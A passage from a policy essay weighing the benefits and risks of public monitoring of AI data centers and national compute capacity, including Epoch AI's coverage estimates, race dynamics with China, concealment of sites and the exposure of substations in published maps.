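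Public monitoring could also give negotiators figures that do not depend on one side's secret intelligence. Beijing would have little reason to accept a CIA estimate, but Chinese engineers could check Epoch AI's calculations and point to specific mistakes. Washington might benefit too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing capacity, but does not assume so. If the government has no such estimate, public analysts may be giving officials new information, not just publicizing what they already know.

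But incomplete monitoring can be too reassuring. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. An official who treated the best-known Chinese sites as the whole of China's program could miss smaller sites and capacity rented abroad.

Accurate estimates could encourage a race, too. American politicians used the discovery of China's silos to argue for faster nuclear modernization, and an unexpected Chinese data center could strengthen calls for a larger American one. Chinese officials could likewise cite Horinger's 7% as evidence that they must build faster. Whether publication calms or alarms a rival depends partly on what the rival already believed, which analysts cannot know in advance.

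Publishing the method also shows states what to hide. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor cooling fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of the company's chips. A government could copy that design, put its chips underground or spread them among ordinary offices. Any of these would make a future agreement harder to verify. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, though this change would not reveal a small site.

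Detailed maps might also help someone attack a data center. Epoch AI's public images outline the generators and substations at some sites, and damaging a substation could shut down many computers at once. A major military power could find a large site without the maps, so they would be more useful to saboteurs and to states with weaker intelligence services. In Memphis, the local utility itself published a map of substations at xAI's first data center. Analysts could still report a site's total capacity without labeling its most vulnerable equipment.
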